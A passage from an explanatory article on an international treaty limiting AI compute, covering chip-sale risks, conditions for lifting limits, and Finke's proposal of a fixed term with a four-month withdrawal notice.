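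Selling the chips to China carries a serious risk, because China could use them to train a frontier model quickly if it later left the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the general danger that a country with many chips could break out before others had time to respond, but they prefer accepting it to destroying the chips, which would also end much of the lawful use of AI. American negotiators would have to decide whether better monitoring was worth the risk of facing a stronger rival if the monitoring ended.

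### When to lift the limits

How long a limit lasts affects its cost as much as how strict it is, yet most proposals give little detail about how it would end. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a scientific consensus on how to keep superintelligence safe, among other conditions. Finke doubts that countries would let a council of experts decide this for them. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI.

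Companies would also have a strong financial reason to meet the letter of any condition without making AI safe. If a treaty required certain test results, developers would design models to pass the tests. An end date would be easier to verify, but companies could spend the time until then preparing to race.

Finke recommends combining the two. The limits would last for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Governments could then raise the compute cap in steps. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about that long, so the remaining members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up.
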